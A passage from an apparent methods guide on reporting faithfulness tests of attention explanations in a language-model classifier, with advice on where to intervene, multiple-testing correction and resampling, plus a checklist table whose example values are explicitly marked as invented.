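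The report should also specify where the test intervenes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested importance scores for a model's internal features by changing each feature and measuring the effect on the output. The scores described the last token, and they predicted the effects better when features were changed only there than when they were changed at every token. Only 6 of 15 tests stayed significant after correction for multiple testing, so a report on several layers, masks or explanation methods should list every one tried and make a similar correction.

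Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts. Heads and positions within one text are not independent, so treating them as separate observations makes the intervals too narrow.

The table combines a checklist with a short example of a completed report. **All the results and details in the last column are invented.** Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
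|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the explanation says the model or layer used | Layer 9 used these five words when the model classified the review |
| Model and texts | Model, training on masks, number and length of texts | 12-layer sentiment classifier trained on masked text; 400 reviews of 80 to 120 tokens |
| Layer and heads | Layer, heads, position and measuring point | Layer 9, all 12 heads added together after the output matrix, at the position the classifier reads |
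| Attention function | Function, gates and treatment of sinks | Softmax, no gate; first token always visible |
| Explanation | Method and number of tokens | Top five tokens by integrated gradients |
| Form | Deletion or retention | Deletion |
| Mask | What it changes and where | Values set to zero in layer 9, with the layer's inputs fixed |
| Random baseline | Number, size and source of random sets | 200 sets of five tokens per review, never including the first token |
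| Cosine | Mean, random mean and margin | 0.93, against 0.97 for random sets; margin 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |
| Length ratio | New length divided by old, with the random mean | 0.81, against 0.95 for random sets |
| Second mask | Margin with a different kind of mask | Keys and values taken from other reviews; margin 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| Change in the model's output | Drop in the answer's probability, with the random mean | Mask tokens in the input: 0.21, against 0.05 for random sets; difference 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) |
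| Effect of the layer | Drop after replacing its attention output with an average | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) |
| Check of the score | Result with planted cues | Correct cue in 91% of 400 reviews (88% to 94%); range over five training runs, 87% to 94% |
| Intervals | Method, and number of comparisons tried | 2,000 resamples of whole reviews; one layer and one explanation method, chosen in advance |

These results would support the claim about layer 9. The drop of 0.21 would also support the broader claim that the five words mattered to the answer. It would not show that they mattered through layer 9, because mask tokens in the input affect every layer. If the drop were only 0.05, the same as for random words, the report should say that the layer's output depended on the five words but that there was no evidence the answer did.
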